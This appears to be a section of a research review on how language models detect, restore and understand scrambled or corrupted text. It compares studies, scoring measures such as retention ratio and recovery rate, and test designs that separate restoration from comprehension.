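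Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, looked for signs inside language models that they detect corrupted text. They gave five models prompts in which they had deleted words, replaced words, shuffled inner letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the models' internal vectors to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones. Even in the earliest layers, it scored between 0.96 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another probe used the first layer to predict whether the model would fail to answer correctly, and averaged only 0.78. So corruption can be clearly detectable in a model's internal vectors whether or not the model answers correctly.

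This is weaker than showing that the model detects the damage, because the probe does the classifying. The model may not use the trace, and if asked, it might answer that nothing was wrong. Garg and Beck call an input "repaired" when the model gives the correct answer. Their models never had to write out the original text, so this "repair" is closer to completing the task than to restoring the text.

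Identifying the corrupted words matters most when only part of a text is corrupted, because the reader has to leave the other words alone. Even short corrupted words can be hard to identify. In "a letter form my sister", "form" is correctly spelled, and only the context shows that it should be "from". Successful restoration is indirect evidence of identification, because a model could rewrite the whole sentence without singling out the damaged words. Asking it to mark those words would be a more direct test.

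In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) show that models can restore shuffled word order to different degrees. They took versions of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained from scratch on scrambled English, and trained them further on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and normal sentences from transcribed speech. They measured the share of sentences that a model restored exactly. They also compared grammatical relations, such as "dog" being the subject of "bit", between the restored and original sentences, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

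When words were shuffled within groups of three, the model restored only about 17 percent of the sentences exactly. But its score for grammatical relations was about 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the shuffled sentences. It had recovered much of who did what to whom in sentences that would count as failures under an exact comparison.

The opposite happened with long book sentences whose words had been shuffled throughout. The model restored almost none of them exactly, but related words in its output were about as close together as in ordinary English, so it was producing fluent sentences that were not the originals. These were small models with special training, so we can't infer much from their scores about what a current model would do, but the results do show that fluency is poor evidence of a faithful restoration.

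A reader can also restore text without understanding it. A program with a word list could turn "btoltes" into "bottles" by matching the first letter, the last letter and the set of letters between them. Sperduti and Moreo found that few English words share all three with another word, so the program could restore most words shuffled this way without any information about their meaning.

A model can also understand corrupted text without being able to restore it. Sperduti and Moreo trained one version of BERT on text with shuffled inner letters and another on clean text, and the two performed at similar levels. The model trained on scrambled text had hardly seen the normal spelling of longer words, so it had little basis for spelling them correctly, yet it could use them almost as well. Because it had learned the language in scrambled form, this result is not evidence that a model trained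 on normal text can do the same. *Word Form Matters* approaches that question with SemRecScore, a measure that estimates from a model's internal state how far it has reconstructed a scrambled word's meaning, without requiring it to write the word.

Yu and colleagues make three requests, of which summarising and translating come closest to testing comprehension. A summary can leave out whatever the model failed to understand, whereas a faithful translation has to account for nearly every word. However, the output in their translation example is in English, which makes it hard to distinguish from a restoration.

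| Request to the model | Success is evidence of | Success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a text is damaged, with clean texts mixed in | Detection | Whether the model can repair the text or use it |
| Mark the damaged words | Identification | Whether it knows what the words should be |
| Write out the original | Restoration | Whether it can use the meaning |
| Summarise | Comprehension of the main points | Whether it understood what it left out |
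| Translate | Comprehension of most of the text | Whether it can reproduce the original wording |
| Do the dataset's own task | Comprehension of the parts the answer depends on | Whether the answer came from the text at all |

### Why Cao and colleagues paired recovery with questions

A year earlier, Cao and colleagues had also combined two kinds of test, in a suite called Scrambled Bench. They regarded recovering a sentence as the direct measure of whether a model can handle scrambled text. But recovery is an unusual request, and a model that does badly may have failed to follow the instruction rather than failed to read the sentence. They therefore added question answering, a familiar task, and scrambled the passage that contained the answer. Yu and colleagues treat the two kinds of test as measuring different things, while Cao and colleagues used question answering to help interpret failures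 at recovery.

The check works only in part. Suppose a model cannot recover the golf sentence but correctly answers that Jon Rahm won the tournament. It may have misunderstood the request to recover the sentence, which is the possibility Cao and colleagues had in mind. But the question is also much easier than recovering the sentence, because the four possible answers are spelled normally. The model only has to match "oJn amRh" to one of four names, and it can ignore "gnclcinhi" (clinching).

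Giving a model worked examples is a better way to test whether the instruction was the problem. Cao and colleagues also ran the recovery test with three scrambled sentences and their originals at the start of the prompt. Without examples, when every word was fully scrambled, only the three closed OpenAI models produced text closer to the original than the scrambled input was. With the examples, the open model Falcon-180B did so too, so at least part of its earlier failure came from how the researchers had prompted it.

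### Four outcomes for a single item

Asking a model both to restore a corrupted text and to complete the task it contains has four possible outcomes, each with more than one explanation.

Cao and colleagues present a scrambled problem about two machines, one of which makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9, and which asks how long they will take to make ten between them. GPT-4 first wrote out the whole problem in normal spelling, without being asked, and then correctly answered 36 minutes. This suggests that it understood the problem, but it might instead have seen the problem in training, since it comes from a public dataset released in 2017. A few recognisable words could then have been enough for GPT-4 to recall both the text and the answer. An experimenter could test this by changing the numbers, since a memorised answer would then be wrong.

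**A model may restore a corrupted problem but fail to solve it.** The simplest explanation is poor arithmetic. Giving the model the clean problem as a control tests this. If it fails that too, the corruption did not cause the failure. If it solves the clean version, it may have restored the words one at a time without connecting them into a problem, or the scrambled text in its input may still be interfering.

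An apparently good restoration can also be wrong. In one example from *Mind Scramble*, GPT-4o restored "assumption" as "misconception", which fits many of the same sentences but means a false belief, whereas an assumption may be true. In another of the printed responses, "four dozen" became 4. If a model made that mistake in the bottle problem, the box would hold 4 bottles instead of 48, too few for the eleven players to take 33. Nearly every word of the restoration would still be correct, so an experimenter who counted it as a success would wrongly conclude that the model had read the problem correctly and then failed at the arithmetic.

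A model that solves the task without restoring the text may have understood the text but been unable to spell it out, may have needed only a few words of it, or may already have known the answer. In one example that Yu and colleagues print, the answer is "Benzedrine", the trade name of an early amphetamine. A model that had read about the drug in training could give this answer even if it understood none of the scrambled passage. In some of the printed examples, the question or the answer choices are in normal spelling, which would make it easier to answer from memory. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by relying mainly on questions about news from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised.

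If a model neither restores the text nor solves the task, it may be unable to read the text, or the corruption may have destroyed information that no reader could recover. The model may also have misunderstood both requests, or it may have an ability that it uses only when prompted.

A model can also read a scrambled problem correctly, without writing out a restored version, and still give the wrong answer. In another of the scrambled problems, a train that needs 10 hours at 100 miles per hour slows to 75 after a quarter of the distance. GPT-4 did not write out the problem, but its working used the right speeds and the right fractions of the journey. In a single sentence, it correctly worked out that the slower speed takes 1.33 times as long, then gave the ratio as 1.5. It chose 13.5 hours instead of 12.5. Its working is good evidence that it understood the problem, but its score on this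 item would not reflect that.

### How often the outcomes occur together

Average scores for restoring and solving items do not show how often a model does both on the same item. If a model restores 60 percent of the items and solves 60 percent, it may have done both on anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of them. Researchers have to compare the results item by item to find the actual overlap.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, did this with a different kind of corruption. To stop people from cheating in online exams, they inserted an invisible character after every character of a problem. A person sees normal text, but anyone who copies it into a language model also copies the invisible characters, which break the words into single letters separated by noise. They gave GSM8K problems in this form to Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with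 its extended reasoning mode turned off. They then sorted the responses by whether the model had, without being asked, written out a clean version of the problem before solving it.

| Clean version in the response | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| Faulty | 12.5% | 32.4% |
| None | 10.9% | 21.8% |

The model answered 93 percent of the problems correctly when it restored the text correctly, 33 percent when it wrote no restoration, and 28 percent when its restoration was faulty. These are only correlations, and short problems may be easier both to restore and to solve.

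Zhuo and colleagues tested whether restoring the text helps by telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before answering. Its accuracy rose from 43 to 66 percent, and to 79 percent with a worked example in the prompt. Part of the gain may have come from the model no longer having to detect that the text was corrupted, since the instruction included that information.

The number of responses with no restoration depends on how restoration is defined. Zhuo and colleagues wrote their prompts for Qwen3 in Chinese, while the problems were in English. If the model translated a problem straight into Chinese and then solved it, they counted this as no restoration. Such a response would still be strong evidence of comprehension, and in the tests of Yu and colleagues the translation would count as successful perception.

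Qwen3-30B also did the sorting, with a prompt that defined the three categories, and its judgement of its own work may be unreliable. When the researchers told it to remove the noise, it restored 82 percent of the problems correctly by its own classification, but it answered about a quarter of those incorrectly, compared with only 6 percent of clean problems. Either the noise in its input still interfered after it had written out a clean copy, or some of the restorations it classed as correct contained errors such as a changed number.

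Without an example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B seldom wrote out the restored problem, and in 86 percent of its responses it wrote no restoration and gave a wrong answer. When given one worked example, it attempted a restoration every time and got about half of them right, and its accuracy rose from 10 to 51 percent. The model could handle the corrupted text in many of these problems but did not do so without an example, so its wrong answers alone did not show that it was unable to read the text.

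Zhuo and colleagues also suggest that a model understands the noisy text before it writes the clean version, because it produces "the" as a single token instead of copying the letters one by one. This is weak evidence, since models normally write common words as single tokens, however they worked them out. Correct answers given without first writing out the restored text are better evidence that some of the restoration happens inside the network, although a few may be lucky guesses or memorised. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* makes the same distinction between explicit and implicit removal of noise, and covers typing errors and shuffled letters as well as invisible characters.

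## How the tests are scored and how scores can be compared

Zhuo and colleagues sorted responses one at a time, so they could see how often a correct restoration and a correct answer occurred together. Most studies of corrupted text report only a single number for each model and condition. Changing the formula for that number can shrink the gap between two tasks or even reverse it.

### Accuracy and the retention ratio

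Yu and colleagues score most completion tests by exact-match accuracy:

accuracy = answers identical to the answer key ÷ all items

Exact-match scoring suits yes-or-no questions and maths problems, whose answer is one number. It is harsher on SQuAD, where the answers are phrases, because a model that gives "Benzedrine" when the key has "Benzedrine Inhaler" gets no credit. Mistakes in the key also count against the model. The appendix to *Mind Scramble* prints the same CSQA question twice, once with "theatre" as the key and once with "catwalk", which is not among the five choices.

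To compare models that start from different levels, Yu and colleagues divide one accuracy by another:

retention ratio = accuracy on corrupted text ÷ accuracy on clean text

GPT-4o solved 91.8 percent of the clean maths problems and an average of 80.6 percent across eleven kinds of reordering, so the ratio of its reordered score to its clean score is 87.8 percent. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fell from 59.3 to 24.7 percent, a ratio of 41.7 percent. The ratio can exceed 100 percent, as GPT-4o's does on BoolQ, where it is 101.1 percent.

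The average depends on which corruptions go into it. The eleven corruptions are weighted equally. Five change letters, three reorder words and three reorder sentences. Shuffling sentences makes the maths problems harder, but it hardly changes a CSQA item, which is often a single sentence. Three of the eleven CSQA scores are therefore close to the score on uncorrupted text for every model, which raises the average.

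For MBPP, the programming dataset, Yu and colleagues report cosine similarity instead of accuracy. They convert each response into a vector and compare it with the vector of a reference response:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The reference is GPT-4o's own response to the clean prompt, so GPT-4o automatically gets a perfect score on clean text. Another model can lose points for writing a correct program in a different way. MBPP comes with test cases, so running the programs on those would have been a more direct check.

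Yu and colleagues also use cosine similarity to score summaries and translations. A wrong number in an otherwise faithful summary would probably change the score very little. It is also unclear what score would indicate no comprehension. Gemma-2-2B's summaries scored 0.42 when all letters were shuffled and 0.12 when they were reversed, but it is hard to tell how much of the 0.42 reflects comprehension without knowing the typical similarity between summaries of unrelated passages.

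### Recovery rate

Cao and colleagues score restoration by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Doctro" is two edits away from "doctor". Their recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

recovery rate = (D_scrambled − D_restored) ÷ D_scrambled

D_scrambled is the total distance between the scrambled texts and the originals, and D_restored is the total distance between the model's versions and the originals. A perfect restoration scores 100 percent, returning the scrambled text unchanged scores 0, and moving it further from the original gives a negative score.

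Both the preprint and the published conference version reverse the subtraction in the numerator, which would give a perfect restoration a score of −100 percent. The reported results, however, follow the formula above. GPT-4's restorations of fully scrambled texts were on average 5.47 edits from the originals. Its reported rate of 95.94 percent implies that the scrambled texts were about 135 edits from the originals. GPT-3.5's figures of 29.80 edits and 77.88 percent imply the same distance.

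Because the rate is relative to the amount of damage, it can rise while the restorations get worse. With 20 percent of the words scrambled, GPT-4 scored 93.8 percent, and its restorations still needed 1.69 edits per text. With every word scrambled, it scored 95.9 percent, but its restorations needed more than three times as many edits. The number of edits still needed matters more than the rate to anyone who wants to use the restored text.

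Edit distance also doesn't measure meaning. Writing "46" for "48" counts as one edit, the same as dropping a comma, while an accurate paraphrase can count as dozens. Yu and colleagues instead report accuracy for restored maths problems, but they don't specify whether they count whole problems or single words. If they count whole problems, one wrong word makes the whole problem wrong. Their percentages are therefore on a different scale from the recovery rates of Cao and colleagues, and the two can't be compared directly.

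### A floor measured with random letters

For questions about scrambled passages, Cao and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's accuracy came from the passage. They replaced the letters of the scrambled words with random ones and asked the questions again. A model's accuracy on this version is its floor, which they use in a measure called relative performance gain:

relative performance gain = (A_scrambled − A_random) ÷ (A_clean − A_random)

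Each A is an accuracy. The denominator is the accuracy the model gains from having a readable passage, and the numerator is the part of that gain that remains when the passage is scrambled.

On news questions, GPT-4 scored 97.7 percent with clean passages, 93.4 percent with fully scrambled ones and 62.1 percent with random letters. Its retention ratio, the scrambled score divided by the clean score, is 95.6 percent. Its relative performance gain, which subtracts the random-letter score from both before dividing, is 87.8 percent. This correction matters more for weaker models. Llama-2-70b scored 88.4, 67.9 and 57.2 percent on the same three conditions, which gives a retention ratio of 77 percent and a relative performance gain of 34 percent.

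The questions had four choices, so blind guessing would have earned 25 percent. That would have been much too low a baseline, since GPT-4 scored 62 percent without a readable passage. The model could score this high because the question, the choices and any numerals were still intact. Some choices were probably more plausible than others, and the model may have known some of the answers.

A floor also has to match the type of corruption. Cao and colleagues give one floor per model and use it for every kind of scrambling. But shuffling only the inner letters leaves words of three letters or fewer unchanged, so the difference between inner-letter and full shuffling reflects both letter position and the number of words left intact. To analyze letter position separately, Cao and colleagues compared four kinds of scrambling that each kept two letters fixed and altered the same words.

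### Subtracting the chance level

Yu and colleagues did not measure a floor, but their figures allow a rougher correction. CSQA questions have five choices, so a model that guesses gets about 20 percent right. Gemma-2-2B scored 57.9 percent on clean questions and 20.9 percent when every word was spelled backwards. The retention ratio is 36 percent, as if about a third of the ability had survived. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives a very different result:

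(20.9 − 20) ÷ (57.9 − 20) = 0.9 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 2 percent

A score near 20 percent on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the model may have done no better than guessing. Another table gives the clean score as 59.7, which still leaves about 2 percent.

BoolQ needs a higher chance level because "yes" is the more common answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that "yes" is correct for 62.3 percent of the training questions. On passages with reversed words, Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 75.7 to 52.7 percent, a retention ratio of 70 percent. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives a corrected ratio of (52.7 − 62.3) ÷ (75.7 − 62.3), or −72 percent. The negative ratio means that the model would have scored higher by always answering "yes", but it is not a useful measure of ability. Using 50 percent, the expected score from random guessing, gives a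 corrected ratio of about 11 percent, which is also far below 70 percent.

A strong model may score above 62 percent without reading the passage. Yu and colleagues left the questions in normal spelling, and these came from Google searches, such as whether France has both a prime minister and a president. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that models given only the question did very poorly, but later models have probably learned many of the answers. BoolQ also has a practical ceiling, because when three of its authors relabelled 110 examples, their labels matched the originals only 90 percent of the time. Differences of a point or two between models that score above 90 percent therefore mean little.

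### Whether harder reasoning causes larger losses

Yu and colleagues conclude that corruption harms performance more on tasks that are more logically complex. Averaged over their eight models, the retention ratio was highest on BoolQ and lowest on GSM8K. Guesses are almost never right on maths problems, because the answer can be any number, so correcting for chance lowers the ratios for BoolQ and CSQA but not for GSM8K.

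| Dataset | Chance level | Retention ratio | After subtracting chance | After subtracting chance, letter changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 62.3% | 96% | 83% | 74% |
| CSQA (five choices) | 20% | 82% | 74% | 60% |
| GSM8K (maths) | about 0% | 68% | 68% | 64% |

Subtracting chance accuracy reduces the gap between common-sense questions and maths problems from 14 points to 6. When the average includes only the five corruptions that change letters, the order reverses, and models keep slightly more of their accuracy on maths than on common-sense questions. The comparison with BoolQ still supports the claim, but the clean BoolQ questions may account for some of the remaining gap.

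Yu and colleagues class programming with maths as strongly logical, but results on MBPP, a programming test, cannot settle the question because its similarity score is not comparable with an accuracy score.

A task could also show a larger loss because its answer depends on more words, even if the reasoning is no harder. Suppose a model reads each important word correctly 95 percent of the time. It reads all of them correctly 86 percent of the time if there are three, but only 60 percent of the time if there are ten. A long maths problem may show a larger loss simply because it contains more important words.

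Cao and colleagues sorted questions about scrambled dialogues by type and measured a floor for each type. GPT-4's relative performance gain was 86 percent on questions that ask for a summary but only 30 percent on arithmetic questions. This difference supports the claim, since all the questions come from one dataset. However, the arithmetic percentages appear to be based on 46 questions, of which GPT-4 answered 21 correctly from scrambled dialogues and 15 from random letters.

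On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five choices, GPT-4 scored 66.9 percent on clean problems and 64.2 percent on fully scrambled ones when the prompt included clean worked examples. It kept about 94 percent of its accuracy above chance, while GPT-3.5 kept only 30 percent. GPT-4 may have done better on algebra than on the dialogue questions because the worked examples led it to write out its steps, whereas it had to answer the dialogue questions immediately. The evidence does not support a general rule that harder reasoning causes larger losses, at least across models and kinds of prompt.

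### Whether the corrupted text still determines the answer

A low score shows a weakness in the model only if a perfect reader could have scored higher. Sperduti and Moreo found that few English word forms can be turned into another by reordering their letters, and that BERT could nearly always pick the right candidate when the surrounding text was uncorrupted.

The researchers counted each word form only once, however common it is, and some affected words are among the most frequent in English. "From" can become "form" and "there" can become "three" when inner letters are shuffled, and "who" can become "how" when all letters are. They collected 2.6 million test sentences for inner-letter confusions and 36.2 million for confusions of all letters. BERT's 97 percent accuracy on the larger set still means about 1.1 million wrong choices.

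Accuracy also varied greatly between words. BERT was right more than 99 percent of the time when the original word was "form" or "cloud" (the alternative was "could"). It was right only 39 percent of the time when the original word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". In "could you give me your number there?" it preferred "three" to "there". Confusing these two words is an obvious risk in a maths problem, although the grammar around a number usually shows which one is meant.

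Sperduti and Moreo also looked for lost information by further training their small BERT models for scrambled text. The training text had the letters of each word in alphabetical order, which removes all information about their original order. The table gives each model's average score on eight language tasks, out of a maximum of 1.

| Training text | Average after 500,000 steps | Average after 2 million steps |
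|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | not trained further |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The model with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the clean one, while the model with fully sorted letters stopped improving. Sperduti and Moreo infer that only full sorting destroys information that the model needs. The results suggest this, but the clean model had only a quarter as much training, and a longer run might have widened the gap again. The differences are also small, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

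Some of the corruptions that Yu and colleagues use destroy much more. Deleting the first letter of every word turns both "nine bottles" and "wine bottles" into "ine ottles". Shuffling the words can separate numbers from the things they count. In one of their maths problems, Julie has saved $1,500 towards a $2,345 bike and plans to mow 20 lawns, deliver 600 newspapers and walk 24 dogs. She earns $20 per lawn, 40 cents per newspaper and $15 per dog, so she will have $155 left after buying the bike. If the sentence about her plans is shuffled, a reader could just as well conclude that there are 24 lawns and 20 dogs, which would leave her with $175.

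GPT-4o's scores fit this explanation. It solved 82.7 percent of the maths problems with all letters shuffled, 68.3 percent with reversed words, and 56.3 percent with shuffled word order, its lowest score. Gemma-2-2B, a weak model, had a different pattern. It solved 1.3 percent of the problems with reversed words, and missing information cannot explain this failure because reversing words removes no information.

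### What happens to the numbers

Shuffling the digits of "2345" produces another valid number, so it matters whether a test alters numerals. Cao and colleagues left them intact. Yu and colleagues give no general rule, but numerals are unchanged in their letter-shuffled examples. They print no example of a number among reversed words. If their program also reversed digits, 24 dogs would become 42, and some of the very low maths scores under reversal would reflect changed problems.

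Numbers written as words don't have this protection. "Four dozen" became "rfuo zneod" in the problem where GPT-4o misread the quantity as 4 bottles. Scrambling can therefore damage two equally difficult problems to very different degrees if one contains "48" and the other contains "four dozen".

Later studies differ in how they treat digits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) alters only letters in GSM8K, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or doubling it. Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters between digits as well, but left the digits in order.

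Intact numerals also raise the score a model can get without reading the words. A model that can read only "20", "600" and "24" might multiply or add them in some familiar way and occasionally be right. The best way to measure how often this happens is to test the model with random letters around the same numerals.

### Five conditions for the same problems

An experimenter can combine these methods to find out where a model's accuracy goes. The model receives the same maths problems in five conditions:

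1. It solves the clean problem.
2. It solves the corrupted problem.
3. It restores the corrupted problem without solving it.
4. It solves its own restoration in a fresh session, where the corrupted text is no longer in its input.
5. It solves a version with random letters in place of the original ones and the numerals left intact.

Cao and colleagues used every condition except the fresh session in their tests on news questions, and Yu and colleagues used the first three on GSM8K. The fresh session would show why Zhuo and colleagues' model still answered about a quarter of the problems incorrectly after apparently restoring them. The wrong answers would persist if the restorations contained errors, but most would disappear if the noise in the input was interfering.

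The following scores are invented. Both models solve 60 percent of the corrupted problems, so an ordinary completion test could not tell them apart.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean problem solved | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted problem solved | 60% | 60% |
| Problem faithfully restored | 95% | 65% |
| Own restoration solved in a fresh session | 86% | 62% |
| Random-letter version solved | 10% | 10% |

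Subtracting the scores shows where each model loses its accuracy:

| Comparison | Model A | Model B | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean − corrupted | 30 | 30 | The whole loss from corruption |
| Clean − own restoration | 4 | 28 | The loss from errors in the restoration |
| Own restoration − corrupted | 26 | 2 | The loss when the model has to work from the corrupted text directly |
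| Corrupted − random letters | 50 | 50 | What the model still gets from the corrupted words |

Model A can repair the text when asked but makes little use of that ability while solving problems. Model B cannot repair many of the texts. Training Model A to write out a restoration before answering might recover most of its loss, but the same training would help Model B little. Both models have a retention ratio of 67 percent and a relative performance gain of (60 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 62.5 percent, so neither measure distinguishes them.

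The restoration score measures the share of problems copied faithfully, not the share answered correctly, so subtracting it from the other scores would be meaningless, but it can be used to predict the score in the fresh session. Suppose Model A solves 90 percent of the problems it restores faithfully and 10 percent of the rest. With a restoration score of 95 percent, the predicted score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86 percent, which matches the table. An actual score well below the prediction would suggest that some restorations counted as faithful contained a damaging error, such as a changed number, while a score well above it would suggest that the scoring penalised harmless differences in wording. Both inferences assume that the problems a model restores well are not also unusually easy to solve.

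If the restoration prompt mentions the corruption, the prompt for solving the corrupted problem should too. Otherwise, part of Model A's 26 points might come from failing to detect the corruption. In the random-letter condition, the prompt should require an answer, because a model that refuses to solve gibberish would score zero and make the floor look lower than it is.

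## What happened when models took both kinds of test

In 2023, Cao and colleagues had language models restore 418 short texts from recent news and answer 346 questions about such texts. The table shows, for texts with all letters shuffled, how much of the edit distance each model removed and how much of the accuracy gained from a readable passage it kept. The models are old now, but the results still bear on whether models that are better at restoring a text are also better at using it.

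| Model | Damage removed, no examples | Damage removed, three examples | Question-answering gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model) | 19% | 37% | 58% |
| Falcon-180B | below 0 | 13% | 28% |
| Llama-2-70B | below 0 | below 0 | 34% |
| Flan-UL2 (from Google) | below 0 | below 0 | 7% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests, but restoration scores collapse sooner. Without examples, text-davinci-003 removed less than a fifth of the damage, yet it kept more than half of its gain on the questions. Llama-2-70B's restorations were further from the originals than the scrambled texts were, but it still kept about a third of its gain on the questions. Part of the difference arises because a model can answer the questions by matching a few words to one of four choices. A negative restoration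 score can also mean that the model did not follow the request or kept writing after the text ended, since every extra character counts as an edit.

The examples in the prompt doubled text-davinci-003's restoration score, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by five points and changed GPT-4's by half a point. The restoration scores of the weaker models therefore depend a good deal on the prompt.

A model's score on clean text can be a poor predictor of its score on scrambled text. Flan-UL2 correctly answered 98.6 percent of the questions about clean passages, slightly more than GPT-4. With fully scrambled passages it scored 49.7 percent, only three or four points more than when random letters replaced the words.

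Cao and colleagues also ran a small training experiment that separates the two tests better than comparing different models does. They trained copies of Llama-2-13B further on text from Wikipedia. One copy got clean text, another got text with some words fully shuffled, and a third got text with two neighbouring letters swapped in some words, as in ordinary typing errors. The clean text made little difference in most of the tests. The fully shuffled text improved both restoration and question answering. The swaps greatly improved restoration of words whose first letter stayed in place, but barely improved question answering. Since the copies differed only in this extra training, the result suggests that a model can get better at restoring text without getting much better at using it.

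### Eight models on the same maths problems

A year later, Yu and colleagues asked eight models to solve and to restore 1,200 problems from GSM8K. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentage solved, then the percentage restored.

| Model | Clean, solved | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3 | 29.8 / 53.2 | 6.5 / 16.6 | 1.3 / 5.0 |
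| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 | 73.8 / 86.8 | 30.8 / 30.1 | 2.3 / 11.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.8 | 78.3 / 91.4 | 36.0 / 47.8 | 3.1 / 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 59.5 / 54.7 | 15.8 / 14.6 | 1.5 / 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 88.0 / 85.9 | 51.3 / 39.5 | 3.6 / 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.0 | 64.0 / 95.4 | 32.8 / 72.8 | 5.8 / 68.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 79.2 / 94.5 | 45.0 / 68.3 | 25.7 / 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 89.8 / 97.5 | 82.7 / 93.8 | 68.3 / 95.3 |

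The researchers also rearranged only the letters at the start of each word, or only those at the end. Both changes lowered scores less for nearly every model. With the ends rearranged, even Gemma-2-2B scored 87.1 percent on restoration and solved 40.3 percent of the problems.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the similar accuracy rankings that the two tests agree. For six of the eight models, the five corruptions rank in the same order of difficulty on both tests. The exceptions are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were least accurate at completing tasks when words were reversed, but least accurate at restoring the text when words were fully shuffled.

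This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Full shuffling and reversal do far more damage than the other three corruptions, so those two would produce the lowest scores on almost any test that involves reading the words. Rankings also don't reflect the size of the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo restored 68.1 percent of the reversed text but solved 5.8 percent of the reversed problems, and this still counts as perfect agreement in the ranking.

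### What the restoration score counts

Yu and colleagues do not say whether the 68.1 percent is a percentage of whole problems or of single words, so it cannot yet be compared with the 5.8 percent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 95.4 percent in the table above was probably calculated with a more lenient rule than whole-problem exact match, based on a rough comparison with the results of Cao and colleagues. When they shuffled only inner letters, the model's restorations were on average 6.94 edits from the originals, compared with about 76 for the scrambled texts. If 95.4 percent of those restorations had been perfect, the remaining 4.6 percent would have needed about 150 edits each (6.94 ÷ 0.046), twice as many as the scrambled texts. That is hard to believe of a model that removed 91 percent of the damage overall. The comparison is only rough because school maths problems may be easier to restore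 than news, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68.1 percent means very different things depending on the scoring rule. If it is the share of problems copied perfectly, the model had most of the problems in readable form. If it is the share of words copied correctly, and the errors were spread evenly, hardly any problem would have been copied without errors.

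### Predicting solutions from restorations

If a model solved a scrambled problem by first restoring it and then working from the clean copy, its two scores would predict how many problems it solves:

predicted accuracy = share of problems restored × accuracy on clean problems

For GPT-3.5 Turbo on reversed letters, this calculation gives 0.681 × 77.0, or about 52 percent, but the model solved 5.8 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B on fully shuffled letters, it gives 0.395 × 97.0, or about 38 percent, and the model solved 51.3 percent.

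The formula assumes that the restoration score counts whole problems, and that the problems a model can restore are no easier or harder to solve than the rest. It also assumes that the model restores text as well while solving a problem as it does on request, and that it never solves a problem it cannot restore. The next table shows the predictions averaged over all eight models.

| Corruption | Predicted | Solved |
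|---|---|---|
| Ends of words rearranged | 79% | 79% |
| Starts of words rearranged | 76% | 73% |
| Inner letters shuffled | 71% | 70% |
| All letters shuffled | 42% | 38% |
| Letters reversed | 33% | 14% |

The close match in the upper rows is partly due to errors that cancel out. With inner letters shuffled, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher than predicted, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9 points lower. But with letters reversed, all eight models scored lower than predicted.

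GPT-3.5 Turbo restored 68.1 percent of the problems and could solve 77.0 percent when they were clean. Even if the restorable problems were the hardest ones, these two groups would have to overlap in at least 45.1 percent of the problems (68.1 + 77.0 − 100). The model solved only 5.8 percent of the corrupted problems, so the gap does not depend on assuming that restoring and solving are independent. The scoring rule is a much more serious doubt. If the score counts words, the share of problems restored intact could be tiny, and solving 5.8 percent would not be surprising.

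The result for Llama-3.1-70B is more reliable. It solved 51.3 percent of the fully shuffled problems, including at least 11.8 percent for which it had not produced a restoration that counted as correct. This gap would remain even if restorations were scored by word instead of by problem, because the share of problems restored perfectly can hardly be larger than the share of words restored correctly. A strict rule might have rejected good restorations over a comma or an introductory phrase, but the model scored 95.2 percent when only the ends of words were rearranged, so it could evidently give its answers in an acceptable form.

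Two comparisons depend less on the scoring rule. The first is between two conditions within a single model, where the restoration score presumably counts the same thing in both. GPT-4o-mini restored more of the reversed text than of the fully shuffled text (80.7 versus 68.3 percent), but it solved far fewer of the reversed problems (25.7 versus 45.0 percent). GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

On fully shuffled text, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked second at restoring the text but fifth at solving the problems, while Llama-3.1-70B ranked fifth at restoring and second at solving. GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker at maths in general, but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy when the text was shuffled, keeping 43 percent compared with 53 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

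Psychologists use the term dissociation for cases where a subject has one ability but lacks another, and they take it as a sign that the two abilities are separate. A single dissociation may only mean that one test is harder. Two subjects with opposite patterns rule that out, because if difficulty were the only difference, the subject who did better on the harder test should also do better on the easier one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B show opposite patterns, though only weakly, since both models had some success at both tests.

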